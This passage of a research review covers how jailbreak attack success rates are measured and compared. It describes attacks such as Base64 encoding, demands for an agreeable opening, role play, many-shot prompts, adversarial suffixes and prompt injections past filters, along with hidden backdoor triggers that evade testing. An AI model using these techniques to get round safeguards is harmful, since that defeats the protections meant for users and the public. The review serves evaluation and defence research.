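| First system | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.84 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.46 |
| Second system | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.80 | 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.60 |

The judge misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second. Readers could not detect this from a paper that reported only "80% agreement with human raters", and testing more prompts would not remove the 14-point gap.

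Researchers who know both error rates can undo the bias by solving the formula for a:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the first system and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for the second. The error rates have to come from people labelling a separate sample of each model's responses, because a pooled sample would average away the difference in error rates between the models.

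False positives matter most for models that rarely fail, because when a is close to zero, the expected rate is close to the FPR, whatever the TPR. In tests by Li and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a rate of 0.19% on plain AdvBench requests and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.92%. This tenfold difference is one request against ten out of 520, and a judge that wrongly flagged 2% of Claude's refusals could produce all of it. Li and colleagues took a majority vote over nine verdicts on each response, which removes most of the judge's random errors but none of its consistent ones. Checking a false positive rate this low takes a lot of labelling. If people read 100 harmless responses and the judge had flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could still be about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 harmless responses with none flagged.

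Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mislabeled Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. They also cite a case where the choice of judge reversed a ranking. Claude Haiku's attack success rate was 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 40% under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

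Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of the judge systematically, with eight attacks on three models. Their first judge counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier that other researchers had trained on human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. The third was the language model Qwen3-30B, which followed the written scoring instructions of a benchmark called StrongREJECT. It marked whether the response refused (r = 1) or not (r = 0), rated its specificity s and convincingness c from 1 to 5, and combined them as

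z = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

A response counted as a success if z was above 0.5, so a vague answer that didn't refuse would fail.

Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the first judge, 62.7% according to the second and 2.7% according to the third. The team read the 50 responses selected for Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which was neither a refusal nor any help. The classifier wasn't always intermediate in strictness, since it gave DeepInception a success rate of 0% while the Qwen3 judge gave it 37.3%.

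The study mainly ranks attacks, but its results also show how a judge can change the comparison between models. The table gives success rates for the rewriting attack and for PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the prompt.

| Attack | Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Refusal phrases | 88% | 96% | 90% |
| PAIR | Classifier | 60% | 44% | 34% |
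| PAIR | Qwen3-30B | 8% | 34% | 20% |
| Rewriting | Refusal phrases | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| Rewriting | Classifier | 4% | 34% | 8% |
| Rewriting | Qwen3-30B | 0% | 64% | 4% |

Under PAIR, Llama 2 was the most vulnerable model according to the classifier and the least vulnerable according to Qwen3-30B. Under rewriting, Vicuna and Qwen3 were equally vulnerable according to the first judge but 60 points apart according to the third, Qwen3-30B. A researcher could base a theory about post-training on either judge's results. When the team averaged over attacks, though, Vicuna had the highest rate under all three judges. The team ran the experiment only once. It also didn't check Qwen3-30B's judgments against human labels, and the same model had guided the PAIR attack, so Qwen3-30B isn't necessarily right where the judges disagree.

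A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, it will wrongly count 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39.5% of requests as successes over 50 independent attempts. In the experiment with 100 repetitions, the measured success rate was 100% with the first judge, 80% with the second and 50% with the third, and some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Researchers who report the best of many attempts therefore need to validate the judge on the responses it selects as well as on a random sample.

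### Different rates under the same name

The serving layer can change the rate of harmful responses even when the model name stays the same. Li and colleagues sent the AdvBench requests, with no attack added, to DeepSeek V3.2 through two of DeepSeek's test interfaces. One interface returned harmful responses to 211 of the 520 requests (40.58%), and the other to nine (1.73%). On 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, the rates were 53.5% and zero.

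The difference may come from how the two interfaces handle requests, judging by the code in the paper's appendix. The interface with the higher rates is a text-completion service, and the researchers gave it the bare request as a passage to continue. The other is a chat service, which received the request as a user's message. Developers train models to refuse mostly by using conversations, so a request without the chat format may not trigger a refusal. The high rate reflects a real weakness if attackers can use the completion interface. But someone who compared that 40.58% with the rate for another company's chat model would be comparing two interfaces, and might easily blame DeepSeek's training for the gap.

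Reasoning settings can have equally large effects. In Conley and Chang's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, turning reasoning on cut the multi-turn rate by 44.83 points, from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-prompt rate from 34.15% to 23.98%. They call the change "model-identical", which would mean that the same weights produced the rates with and without reasoning, but they give no source for that. The best evidence is from xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025), which announced the previous version and states that the same weights handle both modes, with system prompts switching between them. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Fast and Agent Tools API* (2025), which announced the newer model, lists a reasoning and a non-reasoning variant without stating whether they share weights. They probably do, but if xAI trained them separately, different post-training might explain part of the 44.83-point drop.

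Reasoning doesn't always lower attack rates. In xAI's own tests, the larger Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain harmful requests with reasoning on and 5% with it off. But when Li and colleagues wrote a misleading start to the reply of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the model gave harmful responses to none of the AdvBench requests in its slow reasoning mode and 35.2% in its fast mode. A tester who leaves each model on its default setting may therefore be comparing reasoning modes without realising it.

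Attack success rates also depend on how reasoning is scored. Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the final answer or the visible reasoning before it was harmful. For four models that can run with reasoning on or off, the average rate on one set of requests was 9.30% with it off and 16.31% with it on. Counting only final answers, the rate with reasoning on was 10.79%, so most of the seven-point rise came from responses where the reasoning was harmful and the answer wasn't. Whether those responses should count depends on whether users can read the reasoning, which researchers should specify in the threat model before they see the results.

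The choice of sampling settings should also depend on what is being compared. Li and colleagues ran each open model with its developer's recommended settings, which meant a temperature of 1.1 for Seed-OSS and 0.6 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. This is sensible for comparing models as people normally use them, but to support a claim about the weights, both models should run at the same temperature, and the comparison should preferably be repeated at several temperatures.

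The cleanest way to measure the effect of a setting is to test every model under each version of it. In the earlier example, researchers reached model A through a bare API and model B through a website with a cautious system prompt. If they can get API access to both, they can test each model with and without that prompt, which gives four rates. If the gap between A and B disappears when the prompts match, the prompt explains it. If the gap remains, they can rule out the difference in prompts as its cause.

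### Checking which model answered

Companies often sell access to a model through several services, and the safeguards around it can differ even when the model's name is the same. Microsoft's catalogue page *grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning* requires customers to add safety instructions and Microsoft's content filter. Microsoft's tests found a significantly higher jailbreak success rate for this variant than for other models the company offers. A customer who follows those rules is testing a different system from someone who calls xAI's own service, although both would report results for "Grok 4.1 Fast". The weights may also differ slightly. Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning* mentions that the detailed safety figures in xAI's publications come from near-final checkpoints, so they may not exactly describe the model that customers get.

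A provider can also change the weights without telling anyone, for example by storing them at lower precision to save money. When the original weights are public, outsiders can test for this by sending the same prompts to the service and to their own copy of the model, then measuring how much the two sets of replies differ. They then shuffle the replies between the two sets many times, measuring the difference after each shuffle. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the two sources probably produce replies differently. *Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 paper by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, applied a test of this general kind to 31 commercial services for four Llama models. At 11 of them, the replies differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights.

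The same weights can give slightly different answers even when the software always picks the likeliest token, as Chouldechova and colleagues also found with Llama, so comparing single replies word for word wouldn't work. A different chat template or temperature would also cause a statistical difference, so such a difference doesn't prove that the weights differ. The test set should include some plain harmful requests, because passing on harmless prompts doesn't guarantee the same refusals.

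Outsiders have no reference copy of a closed model, so they can only check whether the service stays the same. Researchers can send a fixed set of prompts at the start, middle and end of a study and run the same test on the replies. A steady result suggests that the service didn't change, but it doesn't identify which model was running. Researchers should also interleave their tests of the models, because if they test one in March and the other in June, any update in between becomes a confounder.

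### Telling a filter's block from a model's refusal

Most studies count both requests blocked by a filter and requests refused by the model as failed attacks. That is fine for measuring the safety of a product, but it can be badly misleading for a claim about training. Suppose one service blocks 90% of jailbreaks with a filter, and its model gives harmful answers to half of those that get through. A second service has no filter, and its model gives harmful answers to 5%. Both services have an attack success rate of 5%, although the first model gave harmful answers ten times as often to the prompts that reached it.

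Even the 50% and the 5% aren't directly comparable. The filter probably removed the most blatant requests, so the first model received only the rest, which may have been harder to recognise as harmful. To compare the models, researchers need to send all the prompts to both with the filters off. They can do this themselves with open-weight models, but with closed models they need the developer's help.

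Some developers publish separate figures. xAI reports that its input filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of direct requests for restricted biological knowledge, and 20% when the testers added a prompt injection (text meant to override the system's instructions). For chemistry, the figures were 0% and 12%. Multiplying such a miss rate by the model's own answer rate gives the failure rate of the whole system only if both rates come from the same requests and the filter and the model fail independently. They may not fail independently, because a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other.

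Without the developer's help, the form of the reply can give some evidence of whether a filter or the model blocked a request. When Li and colleagues attacked commercial models, Grok 4.1 Fast returned error messages about an illegal operation, while the GPT and Claude models mostly wrote refusals. An error code, or a usage record with no generated tokens, points to a filter. A filter's message also tends to be identical every time, whereas a model sampled at an ordinary temperature will usually vary its wording. Testers can make the difference clearer by adding a harmless instruction to the system prompt, such as ending every reply with a particular word. A model will often follow it even while refusing, but a filter's fixed message won't. Testers should first try the instruction on refusals of plain requests, and check that it doesn't change the attack rate.

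None of these signs is conclusive. A model can learn a stock refusal, and a service can pass a flagged request to a weaker model, whose reply looks normal. Anthropic's service does this for Claude Fable 5. Researchers should therefore record at least four outcomes (blocked, refused, answered harmfully and unclear) and recalculate the gap with the unclear cases counted each way.

### The checks in order

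The first three checks in this table require only the requests and a full description of the method, while the others require the responses or access to the models. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that researchers often can't fix these problems afterwards unless they kept detailed records, so a study should save every prompt, response, setting and verdict from the start.

| Check | Sign that it has failed |
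|---|---|
| Both rates refer to the same kind of request, definition of success and attacker | The languages, categories or denominators differ, or the study never defines a harmful answer |
| The requests are really harmful | Models often answer them without a jailbreak, and readers can't name the rule that an answer would break |
| Both models faced the same number of attempts, combined in the same way | One rate is for a single attempt and the other for the best of many, or the models change places as attempts increase |
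| The judge is equally accurate on both models | Human labels show different error rates for each model, or another judge reverses the order |
| Interface, chat template, system prompt, sampling and reasoning mode match | The gap shrinks or disappears when researchers match the settings |
| Each service ran the same model throughout | Replies to a fixed set of prompts change during the study, or differ from those of the released weights |
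| Filter blocks are separate from refusals | The study counts errors and identical stock messages as refusals by the model |
| The gap is too large for chance | The margin of error for the difference includes zero once researchers group repeated attempts by request or conversation |

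## What the pattern of successful prompts can show

The list of prompts that succeeded holds more information than the attack success rate, which reduces thousands of responses to one number. For example, if a model refuses a request in plain English but answers it when it's written in a cipher, its developers must have taught it some refusals, and the question is why those didn't carry over to the cipher. Black-box evidence is most useful when two possible causes predict different patterns of success, because researchers can then test the prompts on which the predictions differ.

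### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known attempt to explain jailbreaks this way is *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). It proposed the two weaknesses that Zhao and colleagues' survey also describes. One is competing objectives, where safety conflicts with a model's other goals. The other is mismatched generalisation, where safety training doesn't cover all the skills from pretraining.

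Each weakness should make different attacks work. If objectives compete, attackers should do better by asking for an agreeable opening, which makes a refusal unlikely to follow, or by forbidding the usual wording of refusals. If generalisation is mismatched, they should do better by disguising the request in a form that the model understands but that safety training rarely includes, such as a less-used language or Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

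Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests, mostly adapted from the developers' own safety tests, and labelled the responses by hand. Their most informative results come from attacks they ran in several versions.

| Version of the attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 0% |
| Demand for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
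| Demand for a plain greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| The same rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 for the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Base64 for the answer only | 6% | 3% |

The reversed rules are a good control because they keep the attack's length and layout and change only its instructions. On GPT-4, the original rules succeeded on eight requests and the reversed rules on none. The evidence from the agreeable opening is weaker, since the difference between seven successes and two could be due to chance.

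The Base64 results fit mismatched generalisation less well. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost never gave a harmful answer to encoded requests, but 91% of its responses were unclear because it couldn't follow the encoding, which fits the idea that the attack exploits a skill. But encoding the request alone had little effect on GPT-4, and asking for an encoded answer as well nearly quadrupled the success rate. Wei and colleagues suggest that the text a model has already written affects whether it then refuses, which is also how the agreeable opening works. Base64, their standard example of mismatched generalisation, may therefore depend partly on competing objectives.

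A popular role-play attack succeeded on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude, although another attack, which combined several techniques, succeeded against Claude 84% of the time. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play framing. It had probably learned to refuse the framing itself, because a generally more cautious model would not show this combination of results. Wei and colleagues also cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play.

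Neither weakness is itself a location in the sense used here, and a mismatch can have two locations, the corpus and the refusal examples. Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to what the training optimises, rather than to the data or the model's size. They could not retrain GPT-4 or Claude to check this, and acknowledge that they were "limited to indirect confirmation".

Some later work treats the explanation as better established than that. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) combines attack techniques that a model resists individually, and takes the combination's success as validating mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives would also produce this success, since several pressures that are too weak alone could together outweigh the training to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) more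 accurately calls the two weaknesses a "prominent hypothesis" about failures that researchers still don't understand well.

### Attacks that transfer between models

If a prompt built to break one model also breaks another, the two may share a flaw, which may come from something their training has in common. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* about the strings they found with GCG, the search method that uses a model's internals. They searched on Vicuna, in some runs together with Guanaco, another open model, and then tested the strings on commercial models with 388 new harmful requests.

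| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM-2 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 36.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% |

Zou and colleagues suggested that the attacks worked well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's responses. The contrast between GPT and Claude in the first row supports this, but Google's PaLM-2 was almost as vulnerable as GPT-3.5. That comparison is unfair, because PaLM-2 had eight chances to give a harmful answer to each request and the GPT models had one. Adding Guanaco to the search also raised the attacks' success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%, although Guanaco is not a copy of Claude. A content filter in Claude's chat interface may also have blocked some attacks before they reached the model.

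Zou and colleagues proposed a better test: train copies of Claude and GPT-4 on those models' outputs, then see whether attacks on the copies transfer better to the originals. They found that strings optimised on models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of commercial models. But if their hypothesis is right, the gain should appear on Claude in particular, and an average over several targets can't show that.

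Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran a test of this kind on open models. They sent 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. To measure how similar two models were, they took 10,000 harmless prompts, found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours inside each model, and calculated how much the two sets overlapped. A jailbreak's strength on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar.

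Similar models usually have a lot else in common, so the team changed the similarity deliberately. They fine-tuned a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added the student's own refusals of harmful ones so that it would keep refusing them. In all three pairs, the student and teacher came from different model families. Each student became more similar to its teacher, and jailbreaks that worked on the student transferred to the teacher more often, even though the training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. This is good evidence that training on another model's outputs can increase transfer, as Zou and colleagues had suspected. Some of the increase could come from fine-tuning of any kind, which the team could check by training the student on a third model's answers.

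The experiment identified a cause of the transfer, but not of the teacher's weakness. It changed only the student, which gave attackers a better model to practise on but left the teacher exactly as easy to break as before. It therefore doesn't establish Angell and colleagues' further conclusion that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, and not just safety training that fails to generalise.

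How well an attack transfers between two models also depends on the direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that strings optimised on Llama 3.2, the more strongly aligned model, worked better on Qwen than strings optimised on Qwen did on Llama. Any training data the models share is the same in both directions, so it can't explain the difference. A string that breaks a well-defended model may be a stronger attack. Anyone who uses transfer as evidence of a shared cause therefore has to account for how strong each attack is and how weak each target is.

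### How success grows with the size of the attack

Researchers can also vary how much of an attack they apply and study the shape of the resulting curve. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains a long invented conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, followed by the real request. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that on some tasks this never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples and worked consistently with 256. For n examples, they fitted the formula

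−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C n^(−α) + K

where P is the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer, so a lower value means a more effective attack. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a height set by C and a slope set by α. Reaching some target value t then takes n = (C/t)^(1/α) examples. With an invented α of 0.5, training that doubled C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, but the attack would still work eventually.

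Ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning raised the curve without making it less steep, as did training on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. Anil and colleagues also found power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. These results suggest but do not establish that the slope reflects a general ability acquired in pretraining and the height reflects post-training. If so, one curve could separate the effects of the two stages.

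But other changes can also move the height. When Anil and colleagues replaced the labels marking who was speaking, the height changed substantially while the slope hardly changed. If two models' curves differ only in height, the difference could come from their training or just from the prompt format.

Post-training can change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, including attacks with up to 65 examples, each attack followed by a proper response. On a test of insults, the slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, or practically flat. The longer attacks in the training data may explain why this result differs from the earlier study's, but the two studies also used different models.

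The choice of formula matters as well. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Scaling Laws for In-Context Learning*, treat the model as weighing up which behaviour the prompt is demonstrating. For two behaviours, their formula implies that

odds of harmful behaviour after n examples = initial odds × r^(Kn)

where r is how much better the harmful behaviour predicts each example than the safe one does, and K (a different quantity from the K above) is how efficiently the model learns. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, which share their pretraining, and concluded that post-training had lowered the initial odds but not the model's ability to learn the behaviour from examples.

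That agrees with Anil and colleagues, but a good fit is weak support for the Bayesian interpretation. On small models that Arora and colleagues trained on artificial data, their best formula and two rivals without that interpretation all had an average error of 0.0278. One version of their formula predicted the rest of a curve from its first tenth better than the rivals did, with an error of 0.047 against about 0.066. That is stronger evidence, because a wrong formula is less likely to predict points it wasn't fitted to.

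Models can also have similar success curves under repeated attempts without sharing a cause of failure. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that keeps sending random variations of a request, and fits its attack success rate (ASR) after N attempts with −log(ASR) = aN^(−b). The slope b was similar for many models, while the height of the curve varied. Such a law can arise just from averaging over requests of different difficulty. A request that succeeds with probability p on each attempt fails on all N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. If the density of requests at very small p is proportional to p^(b−1), the average of these failure probabilities falls roughly as N^(−b). The slope then depends on how many nearly impossible requests the test contains, so models tested on the same requests might have similar slopes for that reason alone.

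The data were also more complicated than the formula. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) points out that attacks on each request in the original experiment stopped after the first success or after 10,000 attempts, so requests did not each get a fixed number of independent attempts. In a LessWrong discussion of the attack, *Best of N Jailbreaking*, a commenter noted that circuit breaking, a training defence, did change the slope slightly.

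Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that there is a fixed power law. Across five open models, with up to 10,000 variations of each request, the slope kept changing as N grew. Other researchers had reported that the failure rate eventually falls exponentially, and Biroli found that using a limited set of requests could cause this. Once only the hardest request is left, the average failure rate is proportional to (1 − p)^N for that request, which falls exponentially with N.

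Biroli replaces the power law with a statistical model that has five numbers, including one for "baseline safety" and one for susceptibility to variations. It predicted the results for 10,000 variations well after being fitted to 100. The names are still interpretations, since Biroli didn't retrain any model to see which numbers changed. Biroli also adjusted the strength of the random variations for each model, so a difference between two models' numbers may partly reflect a difference in the attack.

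### Causes among the features of prompts

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, looked for causes directly. They combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful requests and sent all 5,000 prompts to seven models. They used simple rules and GPT-4o to label each prompt for 37 features, such as its length or a commanding tone. Their system, Causal Analyst, then learned a graph of which features affect which outcomes. It identified the number of steps in the task as a direct cause of harmful answers, along with "Positive Character", meaning that the prompt gives the model an idealised personality.

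The 35,000 attempts contain less independent information than 35,000 unrelated prompts would, because many of the 37 features belong to the template and there were only 100 templates. Features also occur together within templates. If templates with a positive character also tend to be longer and more elaborate, the system has to separate these influences statistically. Wei and colleagues' reversed rules are a simpler and stronger test because they deliberately changed one feature. However, Pan and colleagues then built the identified features into new attacks and success rates rose, which supports their claim that the features matter.

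Even a perfect graph of this kind would not show which part of training caused a failure. The study estimates the effect of do(prompt feature) on finished models, whereas a claim about training needs the effect of do(training choice). The seven models came from five developers and differed in size, data and post-training, and nobody varied any of these separately. An idealised personality in the prompt might work because the refusal examples contained little role play, because the model learned to stay in character from fiction in the corpus, or because preference optimisation rewarded doing so.

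### Choosing between two causes

An example with invented numbers shows when prompts can help. Suppose a model often gives harmful answers when an attacker puts the request in a cipher and also demands an agreeable opening. Researchers suspect either that its refusal examples were too narrow, covering only plainly worded requests, or that its preference optimisation rewarded obedience too strongly. They consider the two equally likely. Bayes' rule tells them how to update:

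new odds = old odds × P(result | narrow examples) / P(result | excessive obedience)

This fraction is the likelihood ratio. If the combined attack is 80% likely to work under either cause, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many prompts of this type the researchers send.

A better test separates the effects of the cipher and the agreeable opening. The researchers write each harmful request in four versions: plain, in the cipher, with the agreeable opening, and with both. They also send harmless tasks in the cipher to check that the model can read it. Before running the test, they write down how likely each outcome would be under each possible cause.

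| What raises the attack rate on its own | If refusal examples were narrow | If obedience was excessive | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the cipher | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 |
| Only the agreeable opening | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1/6 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 |

If only the cipher raises the rate, the odds become 6 to 1, and the probability of narrow refusal examples rises from 50% to about 86%. A second batch of requests in the same cipher would mostly confirm what the first showed, so it would not multiply the odds by six again. The researchers would learn more from a different cipher or a different way of applying pressure.

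The 86% also depends on there being only two possible causes. The tokeniser could be a third, if it splits the cipher into fragments that let the model work out the request but not recognise it as something to refuse. Suppose this cause also gives the cipher result a probability of 0.60, and all three start out equally likely. The probabilities are then 0.60/1.30 ≈ 46% for narrow examples, 46% for the tokeniser and 8% for excessive obedience. The cipher result therefore makes excessive obedience unlikely but doesn't distinguish between the other two causes. The researchers could next try unusual formats that leave ordinary words intact. The model would still fail to refuse if its refusal examples were too narrow, but not if the tokeniser were the cause.

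In a real study, the hardest part is filling in the table's probabilities. Researchers can learn how often narrow refusal examples produce a particular pattern only by training models on narrow and broad examples and attacking both. Without such experiments, the probabilities are guesses, and a researcher who chooses them after seeing the results can make almost any cause look likely.

### What more prompts cannot settle

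Some failures are hard to find with prompts. If a model misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger, which a test prompt contains with probability ε, then m random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^m. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, 10,000 tests still have about a 37% chance of missing it. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that when mε is small, any estimate of risk from random tests can be wrong by at least (5/24)δL, or just over a fifth of the hidden risk. Here δ is how often the trigger occurs in real use, and L is how much harm it adds.

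Choosing each prompt based on earlier answers doesn't remove the limit in the worst case. If the trigger is hidden with suitable cryptography, no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one without knowing the secret. Measurements inside the model can get around these limits if they detect the hidden state better than chance. The proofs cover worst cases, and an ordinary model might not contain such a trigger. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) derives a different limit for agents that combine a language model with external memory. Such a system can in principle run any program, so no general procedure can decide whether it is safe, whatever access the tester has.

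These results are about whether a model is unsafe. Finding the cause is harder, because even complete knowledge of a model's behaviour may not reveal it. Suppose two different training histories would produce models with identical response probabilities for every prompt. The probability of a series of test results is a product of these response probabilities, so it is the same for both histories. The likelihood ratio between the two histories is then exactly 1, however many prompts the researchers send and however they choose them.

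Two real training histories would rarely produce identical patterns of successful prompts, but the patterns can be too similar to tell the histories apart. A developer may have taught a model too few refusals, or taught it plenty and then weakened them with later training, as may have happened with DeepSeek R1. Either history could leave refusals weak on much the same prompts. To distinguish them, researchers would need checkpoints saved during training, or new models trained both ways.

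Chance can also make two models fail on different prompts, even if their developers made all the same choices. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that repeating pretraining on the same data with a different random seed noticeably changed which jailbreak prompts worked on a small model. Changing the data as well made only a little more difference.

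## How far one trained model speaks for its recipe

Training any language model involves chance. Before pretraining, software fills the network with random numbers and shuffles the text, and a number called the seed determines both. Post-training also has a seed, which usually sets the order of the examples. A developer who repeats the training with new seeds gets a different model from the same data and methods.

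A researcher who attacks one checkpoint has a sample of one from the models that its recipe could have produced, however many attacks they run. When two checkpoints with different data recipes have different attack success rates, chance variation between training runs is another possible explanation for the difference.

### Models that share a run, a recipe or neither

Chang and colleagues (the team that compared repeated pretraining runs, not Cisco's) measured how much this luck matters. They used one-billion-parameter base models from DataDecide, a collection released by the research institute Ai2 that includes three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. They gave every base model the same post-training twice, with different seeds, which made 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and used a classifier called WildGuard to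 judge which responses were refusals. This gave them 3,212 rates for each model, one per prompt, showing the share of responses that didn't refuse.

They compared models in pairs by correlating these lists. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models' rates rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. Random sampling lowers the figure. If a model's true rate on a prompt is 50%, 20 responses could easily give 40% or 60%, so even a model compared with itself would score below 1. The team corrected the measured correlation r for this noise:

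corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists. The team estimated each one by splitting a model's responses in half, measuring how well the halves agreed, and adjusting the result to the full 20 responses. For one recipe, models from the same run had a measured correlation of 0.930 and reliabilities of around 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.930 / 0.945 ≈ 0.984. To check the formula, the team repeated the post-training of 12 models with the same base models and seeds. The repeats had an average corrected correlation of 0.9999 with the originals, so the formula seems to remove the noise.

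| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Correlation after removing template and request effects | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Leads of 10 to 20 points that reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.946 | 75.0% | 2.2% |
| A data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.421 | 60.9% | 25.3% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.365 | 58.7% | 26.6% |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. This contradicted Chang and colleagues' prediction that the recipe would matter at least as much as the run.

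Correlations of 0.811 and 0.779 are still high. One reason is that some jailbreaks are strong against almost any model, and some requests are easy for almost any model to refuse. For 1,212 of the prompts, each combining one of 91 attack templates with one of 300 harmful requests, the team could remove this shared part by subtracting the average effect of each template and each request. This left only the effect specific to each combination. The correlation between two runs of the same recipe was then only 0.421, while the correlation between models from the same run was still 0.946.

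How much the variation between training runs matters depends on the purpose of the test. The team took the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another run of the same recipe, where they worked about 93% as often, a difference an attacker would hardly notice. But of the jailbreaks that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, only 60.9% did so on another run, so a list of reliable jailbreaks from one checkpoint partly reflects that checkpoint's peculiarities.

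Rankings of attacks are less stable still. The best of the 91 templates stayed the best in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. The top template can change easily because several may be nearly tied. The full rankings agreed better, with a corrected correlation of 0.741 between runs of the same recipe. But when one template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, a second run reversed the order a quarter of the time, and it did so 8.9% of the time when the lead was above 20 points.

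This weakens the diagnostic tests that compare kinds of attack. If a cipher raises a model's attack rate by 15 points more than an agreeable opening does, the difference could come from the recipe's refusal examples or from something particular to that one training run. Each template in the study had only 5 to 24 prompts. More prompts of each kind would probably make the results steadier, but only a second training run could show whether the difference comes from the recipe.

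The pattern of successful prompts is much better evidence of a model's origin. Chang and colleagues took one model from each of the 75 runs and used the closest list of success rates to identify its sibling, the model with the same base and a different post-training seed. They were right all 75 times with the full set of prompts, and 98% of the time with 50 random prompts. Matching models from an unseen run to their data recipe worked in only 24 of 50 cases, though guessing would have been right in about 2.

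### Repeating a run with the same seed

Fixing the seed made training runs only slightly more alike when Chang and colleagues tested it. They pretrained one of the base models twice more with the same seed, code and data, and the initial weights were identical to the original's. The new models' corrected correlation with the original and with each other averaged 0.844. For this recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between runs with different seeds and 0.985 between models from the same run.

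The likely reason is that graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. In a short test with identical settings, the weights of two runs differed very slightly after one training step. In the full reruns, these differences grew until the weights were about 94% as far apart as those of runs with different seeds.

The team also trained models that shared only the initial weights or only the order of the data with another run. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, against 0.823 for models that shared neither. These results come from a handful of runs on one recipe, so a small effect of the seed could have gone unnoticed. But they suggest that other researchers need a model's weights, not just its seed, to recreate its particular weaknesses.

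### How often a model breaks

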